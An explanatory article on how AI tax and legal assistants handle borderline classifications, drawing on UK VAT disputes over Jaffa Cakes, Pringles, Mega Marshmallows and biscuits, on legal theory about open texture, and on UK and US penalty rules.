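# How AI tax and legal assistants handle borderline classifications

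## Why legal categories have borderline cases, and who settles them

Tax and legal rules sort things into categories, and some ordinary things fall near a boundary. The best-known British example is the Jaffa Cake, a small disc of sponge topped with orange jam and chocolate. Under value added tax (VAT), the UK's main tax on sales, cakes and plain biscuits are zero-rated, meaning the seller charges 0%. A cake stays zero-rated however much chocolate is on it, but a biscuit wholly or partly covered in chocolate is standard-rated at 20%. The tax on Jaffa Cakes therefore depended on whether they were cakes or biscuits, which a tribunal had to decide in 1991.

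People now ask AI assistants questions like this. These assistants are systems that answer tax or legal questions, either by following a script or by running a language model. An assistant can commit to one answer, give odds, set out the arguments on both sides, or refer the user to someone who can decide. Which of these helps depends on why the question is hard and who has the power to settle it.

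### What the tribunal weighed

*The Marshmallow Identity* (2026), an article for tax professionals in Tax Adviser, explains the VAT rule on sweet foods. Food is zero-rated except for confectionery, which is standard-rated. Cakes and biscuits are zero-rated, but chocolate-covered biscuits are standard-rated. This wording is in the *Value Added Tax Act 1994*. The *Value Added Tax (Confectionery) Order 1988* had already put nearly identical wording into the previous Act, so the tribunal worked with much the same text that applies today. There is no generally accepted definition of "cake" or "biscuit".

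Customs and Excise, the department then in charge of VAT, had accepted Jaffa Cakes as cakes since the tax began, though with misgivings. According to *VFOOD6260*, a page from the staff manual of the present tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the department later reviewed the matter and changed its mind, and the manufacturer, United Biscuits, appealed.

The tribunal gave the product's name little weight. Four features suggested that it was a cake. It was made from a thin batter of egg, flour and sugar, like a traditional sponge, rather than from a dough. Its texture was soft, whereas a biscuit should snap. A stale Jaffa Cake goes hard, as cake does, while a stale biscuit goes soft. The sponge was also a substantial part of the product, both in bulk and when eaten. Four other features suggested that it was a biscuit, namely its size, its packaging, its usual place on the shop shelf,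 and the way people eat it, as a snack held in the fingers. Although the features were evenly split, the tribunal judged the product as a whole, found that it was enough like a cake, and allowed the appeal.

### Four sources of difficulty

"Cake" is a vague category, meaning it has no sharp boundary. Vagueness produces borderline cases, in which people who know the facts and the rule still disagree about whether the category applies. These cases also occur outside tax law. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work from 1978 in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and individuals were inconsistent in their own answers.

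More information can sometimes resolve doubt about a classification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates doubts that a better method of inquiry would remove from doubts that no inquiry could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. More facts about the Jaffa Cake would not have settled its classification, since the recipe was not in dispute. But information about the law can settle it for a user who asks today, because HMRC's *VFOOD6200* now lists jaffa cakes by name as cakes, even though the product itself is still odd.

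An ambiguous text, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or only a young one. If a club lets in "members' children" free, a member's forty-year-old son cannot tell from the words whether he has to pay, but the club can tell him which meaning it intended. Nobody can ask Parliament what it meant by a statute, so a court has to choose the meaning. This happened with Pringles, a snack that is about 40% potato, whose VAT rate depended partly on the words "made from the potato". Laura Elizabeth John (2009) describes the argument in *Revenue and Customs Comrs v Procter & Gamble*. The manufacturer said that "made from" meant made entirely, or almost entirely, from potato. A High Court judge decided for the manufacturer on this point, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, noting among other things that ordinary crisps are only about 60% potato.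 Its reading resolved the ambiguity, but it refused to name a minimum percentage, so some vagueness remained.

Missing facts are the easiest problem to fix. Hot takeaway food is standard-rated in the UK, and under the 1994 Act a sausage roll that is warm when the customer gets it counts as hot food if, for instance, the shop heated it to order or kept it in a heated cabinet. A baker who asks only "do I charge VAT on sausage rolls?" has left out the facts that decide the answer, and an assistant can ask for them. If the evidence is still thin, the law relies on the burden of proof, which usually falls on the taxpayer in a tax appeal. However, Tax Adviser reports that the tribunal in a 2026 dispute over giant marshmallows thought the burden should decide cases only exceptionally.

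Sources can also conflict. If a shopkeeper reads on an official web page that a product is zero-rated but finds a court judgment to the contrary, knowing which source outranks the other resolves the conflict. This does not help when the sources have equal authority. In 2003 a tribunal dealing with Pringles Dippers, a sister product, held that the potato snacks in the exception had to consist wholly or substantially of potato. The tribunal that heard the main Pringles case in 2007 thought this was wrong in law and declined to follow it, as it was free to do. The disagreement lasted until the Court of Appeal's decision.

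### Open texture

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why rules have borderline cases. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes are. General words need a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate with them. Around that core is what Hart called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction alone can't settle these cases. In Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether a toy car is a vehicle before any conclusion follows from "no vehicles" and "this is a toy car".

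In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called the uncertainty of rules in borderline cases their "open texture". He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not settled what they want in every case. Lawmakers who banned vehicles from a park to keep it quiet had chosen quiet over cars, but had not considered whether quiet mattered more than children's pleasure in an electric toy car. A rigid definition of "vehicle" would settle that question before anyone had considered it. Precise rules work best where one measurable quantity captures most of what the lawmaker cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts a speed limit, which is clear in most cases, with the offence of careless driving, which has to cover conduct too varied for any single measure.

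Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller denied that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes his claim as the view that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. An English case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*, gives Fuller some support because the appeal court relied on the rule's purpose. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor, and the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him. The appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle under this rule, because the rule was partly meant to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. But a chicken coop is a borderline vehicle, so the case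 does little to show that anyone would have hesitated over a lorry.

Legal theorists disagree about whether the law already contained the answer before the appeal court gave it. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, held that there is virtually always a right answer to a question of legal rights. On Hart's view, the judges had a real choice, and either result would have been lawful. The disagreement between the two courts does not prove either theorist right. On both theories, someone who needs to know what will happen if they tow a coop tomorrow has to predict what the person with power to decide will conclude.

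Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge must deliver a judgment and may not reply that the matter is unclear. An AI assistant has neither the duty nor the power to deliver a judgment.

### How a multi-factor test works

The Jaffa Cake tribunal applied a multi-factor test. In such a test, the decision-maker considers which classification each relevant feature supports and how much it matters, then forms an overall view. There is no formula for weighting the features. Judges have tried to define categories more precisely. In a 1968 case about popcorn, they described confectionery as sweetened food, cooked but not baked, that people normally eat with their fingers. In 2007 the High Court held that neither cooking nor added sweetening was essential, so that definition was no longer reliable.

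HMRC's *VFOOD6120* lists the principles that still apply. Words carry their ordinary meaning, the relevant view is that of the ordinary person in the street, and a product with features of two categories can be placed in one if it has enough of that category's features to qualify. The VAT treatment of other products, including competing ones, is irrelevant, though this principle is easy to overlook. An assistant that reasons "a very similar bar is zero-rated, so yours is too" is relying on a comparison that HMRC does not accept.

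The Pringles litigation shows how little an appeal court will interfere with a tribunal's classification. The tribunal had to decide whether Pringles were "made from the potato" and "similar to potato crisps". About £100 million of tax was at stake, plus £20 million for each future year. On similarity, the tribunal looked at appearance, taste, ingredients, manufacture, marketing and packaging, thought the product was borderline, and decided that it was similar enough. The manufacturer, Procter & Gamble, complained that the tribunal had given too little weight to the shape of a Pringle and the size of the packet. The Court of Appeal replied that the tribunal did not have to state how much weight it gave each factor, because this was "a short practical question calling for a short practical answer". John explains that the judges would have intervened only if no reasonable tribunal, reading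 the statute correctly, could have reached that conclusion.

Under that standard, two tribunals can classify the same product differently and both decisions can survive an appeal. A complete list of the product's features therefore gives some indication of how a tribunal will classify it but does not determine the result, and the more evenly the features divide, the weaker the indication.

### Which sources bind whom

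An authority is a legal source that counts in deciding a question. Authorities differ in whom they bind, and countries rank them differently. Linna and Linna note that continental European systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, though consistent lines of decisions carry great weight there. In UK tax, the order is roughly as follows.

1. Statute. An Act of Parliament binds taxpayers, HMRC and the courts alike.
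2. Regulations and orders. Ministers make these under powers that an Act gives them. They bind the same people, but give way to a higher source in a conflict. The 1988 confectionery order is an example.
3. Decisions of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal. These bind the courts and tribunals below. According to Tax Journal's *How binding are FTT decisions*, the only escape short of going all the way up the court system is to show that one's own case differs enough.
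4. Decisions of the Upper Tribunal, the first level of appeal in tax. The Upper Tribunal states in its own guidance that they bind the First-tier Tribunal. It can depart from its earlier decisions if it is sure they are wrong.
5. Decisions of the First-tier Tribunal, where most tax appeals now start. They settle the dispute between the parties and, as HMRC's *IHTM02085* tells staff, create no binding precedent.
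6. Published rulings and formal statements. A ruling is an official written decision by a tax or customs agency on how a rule applies to stated facts. RPC's *Aozora GMAC Investment Ltd*, a law firm's case note, quotes the judge Lord Justice Bingham, who thought that a statement formally published to the world could bind the tax authority in any case falling clearly within its terms.
7. Private rulings. These can hold the agency to its word towards the taxpayer who asked, provided that the ruling is clear and carries no relevant qualification.
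8. Informal web guidance. This binds taxpayers and courts to nothing, and HMRC only sometimes.

The last three are not law, and a taxpayer usually cannot use the tax tribunal to hold HMRC to them. Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance* explains that the main remedy is judicial review in the High Court, which is generally expensive. It can also fail, as in a case covered by Out-Law News' *Court says inaccurate guidance not binding because no proof of serious detriment*. HMRC's guidance had misread the law, but the Court of Appeal still let HMRC depart from it because the taxpayer could not show that relying on it had caused serious harm.

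A legal source's rank doesn't determine how useful it is to a particular user. The famous Jaffa Cake decision came from a first-level tribunal and binds no other tribunal, but it protects sellers of Jaffa Cakes in practice because HMRC accepts the result. Similarly, a baker with a private ruling on her own product may be safer than one with a favourable tribunal decision about somebody else's, even though the ruling ranks lower.

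### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model produces text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, given the user's question and everything written so far. It learns to compute these probabilities by training on a very large body of text. The program then picks a piece, usually partly at random, so the same question can produce different wording on another day and, for a borderline product, perhaps a different conclusion. Giving the same conclusion each time is called stability.

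In retrieval, a program searches a collection of statutes, decisions and guidance before the model writes, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This can supply a recent judgment missing from the model's training data, and it gives the user a source to check. Retrieval works well for filling gaps in the model's knowledge of the law, but it only partly helps with conflicting sources, since the model must still identify which passage outranks which. Linna and Linna argue that retrieval and similar techniques help with narrow tasks of this kind but do not solve the problem of exercising discretion. They base their argument on the nature of legal reasoning and do not test how reliably any system performs.

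An assistant may also state how confident it is in a classification. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so if it gives 200 classifications 70% confidence each, about 140 should prove right. If 190 do, it is badly underconfident. The confidence it reports to a user is not the probability the model computes for its next word, and the two may differ. Calibration is harder to judge in borderline cases because the only result to check against is usually a tribunal's decision, and on the Court of Appeal's approach to Pringles, another tribunal could reasonably have decided otherwise.

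## Decided disputes: marshmallows, biscuits and sports bars

The dispute over Mega Marshmallows, oversized marshmallows that people often roast over a fire, took four decisions between 2022 and 2026, and the legal test changed during that time. The tax on Jaffa Cakes took a single tribunal decision to settle. In August 2019 HMRC assessed the marshmallows' seller, Innovative Bites, a wholesaler of American sweets, for £472,928 of VAT on marshmallows supplied between June 2015 and June 2019. HMRC thought they were confectionery, and so standard-rated. The company argued that they were ordinary zero-rated food because people buy them to roast.

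HMRC could win by showing either that an ordinary person would call the product confectionery or that it met the definition in Note 5 to the food schedule of the 1994 Act. Under Note 5, confectionery includes "any item of sweetened prepared food which is normally eaten with the fingers". Everyone agreed that the marshmallows were sweetened prepared food, but the judges disagreed about how much the words "normally eaten with the fingers" mattered.

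### An overall impression

In *Innovative Bites Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), the First-tier Tribunal weighed all the relevant features together and asked whether a typical consumer would regard the product as confectionery.

Each marshmallow was about 5 cm tall, compared with 2 cm for a regular one, and a 550 g bag held about 27. The front of the early bags read "perfect for roasting, s'mores or just snacking". (A s'more is an American campfire treat, a roasted marshmallow and a piece of chocolate between two biscuits.) Supermarkets usually shelved them with world foods, and in summer also with barbecue goods, but not with sweets. From 2019 to 2021, 65% of their sales fell between May and October, compared with 56% for the company's other marshmallows. The tribunal inferred that buyers were more likely to roast them than to eat them from the bag.

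HMRC had good points too. Both sides accepted that regular marshmallows are confectionery, and people roast those as well. The bag also encouraged snacking. HMRC noted that shoppers on the company's website reached the product through a page headed "sweets, candy and chocolate", but the tribunal discounted this because the site's algorithm might have put the product there.

When the tribunal asked HMRC how it treated miniature marshmallows, HMRC replied that, depending on the evidence, they were standard-rated as sweets or zero-rated if the seller marketed them for baking. So HMRC already accepted that shelf position and labelling could change the tax on much the same substance. The tribunal said it found the principles "quite difficult" to apply here, but decided on balance that Mega Marshmallows were not confectionery.

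HMRC led its case with how people eat the marshmallows, but the tribunal gave the point no particular weight. It observed only that people might eat a roasted marshmallow off the stick or with their fingers.

### The change of test

HMRC appealed, arguing that a product matching any description in Note 5 is confectionery regardless of its other features. The Upper Tribunal disagreed and ruled for the seller again in *The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Innovative Bites Limited* (2024). It called Note 5 "akin to a rebuttable presumption". A match with one of the descriptions would normally make a product confectionery, but other features, such as a different intended use, could outweigh it. The first tribunal had not said whether the marshmallows were normally eaten with the fingers, but its findings about roasting were enough to support the result.

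The Court of Appeal, in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Innovative Bites Limited* (2025), rejected the presumption, mainly because of the Act's wording. The Act requires courts to read the food schedule in accordance with its notes, and Parliament had written that confectionery "includes" the items described. The legislative history supported the same conclusion. Ministers added the phrase about fingers in 1988, and according to the explanatory note to their order, the main immediate effect was to tax all cereal bars at the standard rate. If other factors could outweigh the definition, every maker of a cereal bar could still argue for zero-rating. The Upper Tribunal had said that the point of Note 5 was to save people from agonising over such products, and Lord Justice Newey could not see how a mere presumption would do that.

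The court allowed one exception, for absurd results. For example, chicken skewers in sweet chilli sauce are arguably sweetened food that people eat with their fingers, but nobody thinks Parliament meant to tax them as sweets.

Under the 2022 approach, the size of the marshmallow and its place in the supermarket were considerations in their own right. After the change, they mattered only as evidence of how people usually eat the product. The 1988 order was supposed to remove uncertainty, and for cereal bars it probably did. For a food that people eat in several ways, it replaced doubt about "confectionery" with doubt about "normally" and "with the fingers".

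The Court of Appeal did not classify the marshmallows because no tribunal had found how people normally eat them. It sent that question to a new panel. Lord Justice Males added that he would not endorse the 2022 conclusion on ordinary meaning, since an ordinary person might well think that neither size nor roasting made a difference. Lord Justice Nugee agreed with both judgments. But HMRC had accepted that it could not reopen the question of ordinary meaning, so the classification now depended on whether people normally eat the marshmallows with their fingers.

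### Counting the ways to eat a marshmallow

The First-tier Tribunal's new panel heard *Innovative Bites Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) on 20 March 2026 and gave its decision eleven days later. It had the same written evidence as the 2022 tribunal. HMRC could have cross-examined the company's witness about how people eat the product, but chose not to.

The panel first had to decide what "normally" meant. The earlier cases the two sides cited had not discussed the word. The company's barrister proposed "more often than not", and HMRC's did not object. The panel agreed, reasoning that each way of eating either counts as using the fingers or doesn't, so "normally" must mean more than 50% of the time. It then considered the four ways of eating that both sides recognised.

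| Way | How people eat the marshmallow | With the fingers? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Roasted, straight from the skewer | No (agreed) |
| B | Roasted, cooled, then held in the hand | Yes (agreed) |
| C | Roasted, inside a s'more | No (disputed) |
| D | Unroasted, from the bag | Yes (agreed) |

HMRC argued that someone holding a s'more is eating the marshmallow with their fingers. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the fingers hold the biscuits, which are used as implements to eat the largely molten filling. Alternatively, it reasoned that the marshmallow has become an ingredient, so the person is eating the s'more with their fingers rather than the marshmallow. In the panel's comparison, someone eating a burger does not eat the ketchup with their fingers.

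There were no figures for how often people used each method, so the panel compared them in pairs. It found that people ate roasted marshmallows from the skewer more often than with their fingers, because a roasted marshmallow is liquid inside and hard to hold, and few people would wait for it to firm up. It also found that uses such as s'mores were more common than snacking with the fingers, because the large size suits s'mores, the bag listed snacking last, and someone who wants a sweet snack will probably buy regular marshmallows. Together, the methods that didn't involve eating the marshmallows with the fingers were therefore more common than those that did, so the seller won.

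The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on how s'mores are classified. In an invented example, people eat 35 of every 100 marshmallows from the skewer, 25 by hand after roasting, 22 in s'mores and 18 from the bag. Both of the panel's comparisons hold, and the skewer and s'more groups give the seller 57. If eating s'mores counts as eating with the fingers, the seller's total drops to 35 and HMRC wins. The panel did not find that marshmallows eaten from the skewer outnumbered the other three groups combined.

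The comparison between C and D also rests on thin evidence. The 2022 tribunal said it could not tell how much people used the product in s'mores. In 2026 HMRC mainly argued that the company had to prove its case and must lose because nobody had proved how often people did any of these things. The panel replied that it had to strive to make a finding before relying on the burden of proof, and that there was enough evidence to make a rational one. It also doubted that the burden lay on the company, though both barristers said it did. A more cautious panel might have decided for HMRC on the burden of proof.

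### A biscuit, a sports bar and a poppadom

Nutella biscuits have a biscuit cup filled with hazelnut spread, a thin ring of a chocolate-like substance, and a biscuit lid. About 1 mm of the ring shows in the gap around the lid. In 2022 HMRC gave the manufacturer, Ferrero, a written ruling that the biscuits were partly covered in something like chocolate, and so standard-rated. The First-tier Tribunal overturned that ruling in *Ferrero UK Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). It held that the substance must lie over the other parts and form at least some of the product's outer surface, and that being visible was not the test. The ring sat below that surface, between two pieces of baked biscuit, so the biscuits were zero-rated.

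That fact decided the case. If the ring had counted as a cover, the tribunal would not have called it too small to matter, because an earlier tribunal had accepted a covering of 1%. In many of the samples, the filling had melted and pushed up through the gap, but the tribunal attributed this to the weather, as the samples had arrived on the hottest day of the year so far.

In 2023 another First-tier panel had considered Blissfuls, a similar biscuit cup with a chocolate layer and a biscuit logo on top. It found that chocolate covered the part that the logo left bare, and held the product standard-rated. The Ferrero tribunal pointed to differences between the products but accepted that its decision might conflict with the earlier one. Neither decision binds the next tribunal. The maker of a third similar biscuit would have one decision in its favour and one against, and an assistant that found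 only one of them would give a misleadingly firm answer.

*Sports bars.* DuelFuel sold a flapjack (in Britain, a chewy oat bar) packaged with a cake or brownie. According to Tax Journal's *DuelFuel Nutrition Ltd v HMRC*, the flapjack was meant to supply energy before exercise, the cake or brownie was meant to supply protein afterwards, and the added nutrients and marketing were aimed at sport. In February 2024 the First-tier Tribunal held that the package was standard-rated, even though cakes are zero-rated and the description included the word "cake". The Court of Appeal records that the tribunal relied partly on Note 5, which covers sweet food that people normally eat with their fingers.

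DuelFuel therefore had an interest in the marshmallow case. It joined the case in the Court of Appeal and argued that the phrase about fingers should cover only things of the same kind as the sweets and fruits listed before it. The court found no common kind in the list that could limit the phrase. DuelFuel then applied for permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, while Innovative Bites stayed neutral. The justices refused permission on 30 July 2025 in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and another v DuelFuel Nutrition* (2025), because the application raised no arguable point of law.

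Walkers' Sensations Poppadoms, which are small, crunchy, flavoured snacks, were standard-rated because they were found to be made from potato and similar to potato crisps. The First-tier Tribunal decided this in *Walkers Snack Foods Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), and the Upper Tribunal upheld the decision in *Walkers Snack Foods Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), mainly because potato ingredients made up about 40% of the product, roughly twice the share of the next largest ingredient, and the snacks looked, crunched and sold much like crisps.

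The first tribunal had given the word "poppadoms" no weight, reasoning that manufacturers can call their products what they like, and had cited Hula Hoops and Monster Munch. The Upper Tribunal thought this a poor comparison because those are brand names, whereas "poppadom" is the customary name of a food. This did not change the result, because the only issue was whether the product was similar to a crisp, and a poppadom can be.

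Walkers also relied on a page of HMRC's website that lists poppadoms as zero-rated. The Upper Tribunal took the entry to mean traditional poppadoms, made mainly from gram (chickpea) flour to go with a meal. An assistant that searched HMRC's guidance for "poppadom" could find that page and give Walkers the wrong answer. A search for "Jaffa Cake" works because HMRC's list names the product that was in dispute.

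A tax expert quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons expected the Walkers decision to apply to other disputes about this exclusion, as Upper Tribunal decisions generally do. The Upper Tribunal accepted that dried potato granules count as "the potato", which would help to classify other snacks. The part about similarity to crisps will carry over less easily, because the Upper Tribunal decided only that the first tribunal's view was reasonable.

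### What an assistant could have told the marshmallow seller

Suppose Innovative Bites had asked an assistant "Do I charge VAT on Mega Marshmallows?" at four different times. The wording of the Act did not change over that period.

In 2015, no tribunal had classified the product. A sound answer would have been that regular marshmallows are standard-rated, that there was a real argument for treating a marshmallow sold for roasting differently, and that the definition in Note 5 might defeat that argument. The assistant could have suggested asking HMRC for a ruling. It could also have advised the company to collect evidence of how customers ate the product, which was missing in 2026. A survey of how people last ate a marshmallow might have helped, because it would have given the tribunal a fact to use. Ferrero had 201 people sort biscuits into those covered in chocolate and those not, and the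 First-tier Tribunal set that survey aside because applying the legal test was the tribunal's job.

Until 21 September 2022, the accurate answer was that HMRC considered the marshmallows standard-rated and that the company's appeal was undecided. After that date, an assistant could have said that a tribunal had found them zero-rated, as ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported. But HMRC could still appeal, and the tribunal had not answered HMRC's leading argument. An assistant could have mentioned that gap from a careful reading of the decision, without foreseeing the Court of Appeal's ruling.

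A confident answer was most likely to be wrong in 2025. The seller had two decisions in its favour until 21 March, when HMRC won its appeal. That ruling did not yet make the marshmallows standard-rated, though it would have been natural to conclude that it did. The correct answer was that the earlier reasoning no longer held, that the tax now depended on whether people normally ate the product with their fingers, and that a new tribunal would decide. The appeal judges had also indicated that the company would have to prove its case. From 30 July, an assistant could have added that the attempt to take the new test to the Supreme Court had failed. Even an official source could have misled it, because the case summary on the UK Supreme Court's website wrongly gives the Court of Appeal's result as "Mega Marshmallows were confectionery".

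In April 2026, the assistant could have answered that the marshmallows were zero-rated, and given the date of the decision and the reason for it. It needed to add that HMRC could apply for permission to appeal within 56 days of the tribunal sending it the decision. It also needed to be careful if a competitor was asking, because the decision rested on a particular size, bag and place in the supermarket. A rival selling smaller marshmallows in a snack-sized bag would have had little to gain from it.

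Every tribunal that classified the marshmallows found them zero-rated. An assistant that replied "zero-rated" on all four dates, with no explanation, would have matched the final result each time. But it would not have told the seller about a £472,928 dispute or a change in the law that could have reversed the outcome. Checking the assistant's conclusion against the eventual result would not reveal these omissions. A fairer check would compare the answer with what a well-informed adviser could have known on the day.

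### What judgments reveal and what they leave out

Decided cases are useful for studying borderline questions because judges have to give reasons. The 2022 marshmallow decision lists seven arguments from HMRC and eight from the company, then explains which ones persuaded the tribunal. That is enough to test whether an assistant can identify the arguments on both sides and the fact that would change the answer. That fact was the height of the ring for the Nutella biscuits, and probably the s'more for the marshmallows in 2026.

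Decided disputes also show disagreement, which is harder to find in guidance. Two panels reached opposite results on similar biscuits, and two appeal judges doubted a conclusion that three other judicial decisions left standing. An assistant that reported doubt in these cases would describe the law accurately.

HMRC sometimes treats undisputed products more leniently than the case law would, and these policies rarely come before a tribunal because sellers have no reason to appeal against treatment that favours them. In the marshmallow litigation, HMRC told the Upper Tribunal that it leaves cooking chocolate and tiny baking marshmallows untaxed by concession, which means it chooses not to collect tax it believes is due. Someone who had read only the Court of Appeal's judgment might conclude that a shop must charge 20% on cooking chocolate, because Note 5 lists chocolates as confectionery.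 An assistant that learned VAT from judgments alone would tell some sellers to charge tax that HMRC does not ask for.

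## Penalty rules: what a wrong classification costs and what excuses it

A seller loses money by charging VAT that HMRC does not require or by leaving out VAT that is due. Neither mistake is easy to reverse, so an assistant cannot treat either as the safe default.

### Too little VAT and too much

Suppose a shop takes £120,000 from a snack it treats as zero-rated, and the snack turns out to be standard-rated. HMRC's *How to correct VAT errors and make adjustments or claims* says sellers must account for the correct VAT whether or not they recover the shortfall from their customers. A shop cannot trace people who bought a snack over the counter. If its prices count as including VAT, it owes one-sixth of the takings, or £20,000. A shop with a 10% profit margin made only £12,000 on those sales. HMRC also charges interest on the late tax.

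The correction normally goes back four years, the same period of sales covered by the £472,928 marshmallow assessment. This limit does not apply if the seller's error was deliberate.

If the shop charges 20% on a snack that is really zero-rated, it either raises its price and risks losing customers to rivals, or keeps the price at £1.20 and hands 20p of it to HMRC. When it discovers the mistake, it can claim back up to four years of tax, but HMRC may refuse because of "unjust enrichment", meaning that the customers bore the tax, so a refund would give the shop money it never lost.

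A seller can avoid that refusal by joining HMRC's reimbursement scheme and promising to pass the money on to its customers. It must have their names and addresses, refund them within 90 days, return anything left over to HMRC within a further 14 days, and pay the administrative costs itself. A firm that delivers snack boxes to subscribers could meet these conditions, but a corner shop could not and would have to argue that it had absorbed the tax, for instance by matching its rivals' prices and accepting a thinner margin.

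HMRC normally rejects any refund claim that contradicts a decision or ruling it has already given the seller. The seller then has 30 days to ask for a review, or can take the matter to the First-tier Tribunal. A seller who does neither can claim again later, but the four-year limit applies to the new claim, so it can no longer cover the oldest periods. An assistant that advises charging 20% to be safe in a borderline case should therefore also tell the user that a refund claim has a deadline and may fail if customers paid the tax.

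### Carelessness in the UK

Whether HMRC adds a penalty depends on how the taxpayer behaved. According to its *Penalties for inaccuracies in returns and documents*, HMRC charges no penalty if the taxpayer took reasonable care but still made an error. A careless error can cost up to 30% of the tax at stake, a deliberate one up to 70%, and a deliberate and concealed one up to 100%. A 30% penalty on a sum the size of the marshmallow assessment would be about £142,000.

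Admitting an error reduces the penalty percentage. In HMRC's worked example, a customer makes a careless error worth £3,000 in tax and admits it only after HMRC finds it, so the penalty can range from 15% to 30% of the tax. For the customer's cooperation, HMRC takes 70% of the 15-point gap, or 10.5 points, off the maximum. This leaves a rate of 19.5% and a penalty of £585. Someone who reports a careless error before having any reason to think HMRC knows about it may pay no penalty.

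In a borderline case, the seller's protection is evidence of care. HMRC's *Reasonable care* tells people who are unsure to ask HMRC or a tax adviser, and a seller who has asked only an AI assistant has arguably done neither. *CH402704*, a page in HMRC's staff manual, lists signs of carelessness that include failing to seek necessary advice, withholding facts from an adviser, and "uncritical acceptance of advice". None of this guidance mentions AI, and HMRC says that what counts as reasonable depends on the person's abilities and circumstances. But HMRC does recognise asking it as a form of care, and a user has more reason to ask if the assistant says the classification is doubtful and suggests contacting HMRC than if it confidently answers "zero-rated".

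An honest mistake can become a careless one if the taxpayer discovers it later and does nothing. Draft legislation published by HMRC on 13 July 2026 would go further and treat an error that a taxpayer knows about and leaves uncorrected as deliberate. HMRC's *Correction of Errors* (2026) gives the aim as certainty about when people need to correct inaccuracies. In *New taxpayer duty to correct errors in tax returns*, Craggs and Williams (2026), two lawyers at RPC, object that the draft does not separate an error from a genuine disagreement about the law. The distinction matters because HMRC can go back 20 years for a deliberate inaccuracy, but only four for one made despite reasonable care.

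The marshmallow seller's case shows why such a rule is awkward for borderline classifications. After the Court of Appeal's ruling in March 2025, the seller had good reason to fear that its product was standard-rated, but it won a year later. If it had lost, HMRC might have argued that the seller "became aware" of the error in 2025. A saved conversation in which an assistant said that standard-rating was likely could become evidence for that argument. Financial News' *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026, when the rules were still a draft, that HMRC would be able to issue correction notices from April 2028.

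### A deduction claimed and a deduction missed

In the United States, disputes over classification typically concern deductions, the expenses that taxpayers subtract from income before calculating their tax. Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Upholds IRS Decision* (2026) describes a woman who deducted the expenses of what she called a home healthcare business. She looked after an acquaintance's daughter, received small payments that she did not report, and kept no separate business records. The US Tax Court, which hears taxpayers' disputes with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), held that this was not a trade or business. She lost the deductions and had to pay a penalty.

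Other taxpayers overstate the amount of a deduction. Bloomberg Government's *Taxpayer Not Entitled to Deductions, Accuracy-Related Penalty Upheld for Substantial Understatement* (2025) describes a taxpayer who deducted $8,350 for state and local sales taxes. The IRS allowed $1,466, and the court upheld both the reduction and a penalty.

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed designer has a $30,000 expense that may or may not be a business expense. She pays 24 cents of tax on each extra dollar of income, so $7,200 depends on the answer. If she claims the deduction and is wrong, she has to pay the $7,200 she owed anyway, plus interest and perhaps a 20% penalty of $1,440, and she has the trouble of a dispute. If she leaves out a deduction the law allows, she pays no penalty but loses the $7,200, unless she notices in time to claim a refund.

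So wrongly paying a tax can cost five times as much as the penalty for wrongly leaving it unpaid, before accounting for how likely each mistake is. An assistant that always leans towards paying more tax would therefore give many American users bad advice. The British shop's position is different because it has to use its own money to pay any tax it should have collected from customers.

### The 20% penalty and how to avoid it

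The main US penalty for this kind of error is the accuracy-related penalty, which is 20% of the underpaid tax it applies to. It covers negligence and any "substantial understatement". The federal regulation (eCFR, *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*) defines an individual's understatement as substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax that the return should have shown.

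Some errors do not count towards that total. The regulation treats an item as correctly reported if there was "substantial authority" for the taxpayer's treatment, or if there was at least a "reasonable basis" for it and the taxpayer disclosed it on the return. In one of the regulation's examples, a man's return showed $2,734 of tax and an audit raised the figure to $12,339, a gap of $9,605. He had substantial authority on a point that accounted for $5,300 of the extra income. Treating that income as correctly reported raises the tax shown on his return to $4,176, so his understatement is only $8,163. That is still substantial, and he still owes all of the tax, but the 20% penalty falls from $1,921 to about $1,633.

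These phrases belong to a scale of confidence levels that US practitioners use to grade how well the law supports a tax position. The regulation places substantial authority above reasonable basis and below "more likely than not", which it defines as a greater than 50% likelihood that the position would survive a challenge. It gives no other percentage. For substantial authority, the weight of the authorities in favour must be "substantial in relation to" the weight of those against. For reasonable basis, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6662–3* (2011) rules out a position that is "merely arguable" and generally accepts one reasonably based on at least one relevant authority.

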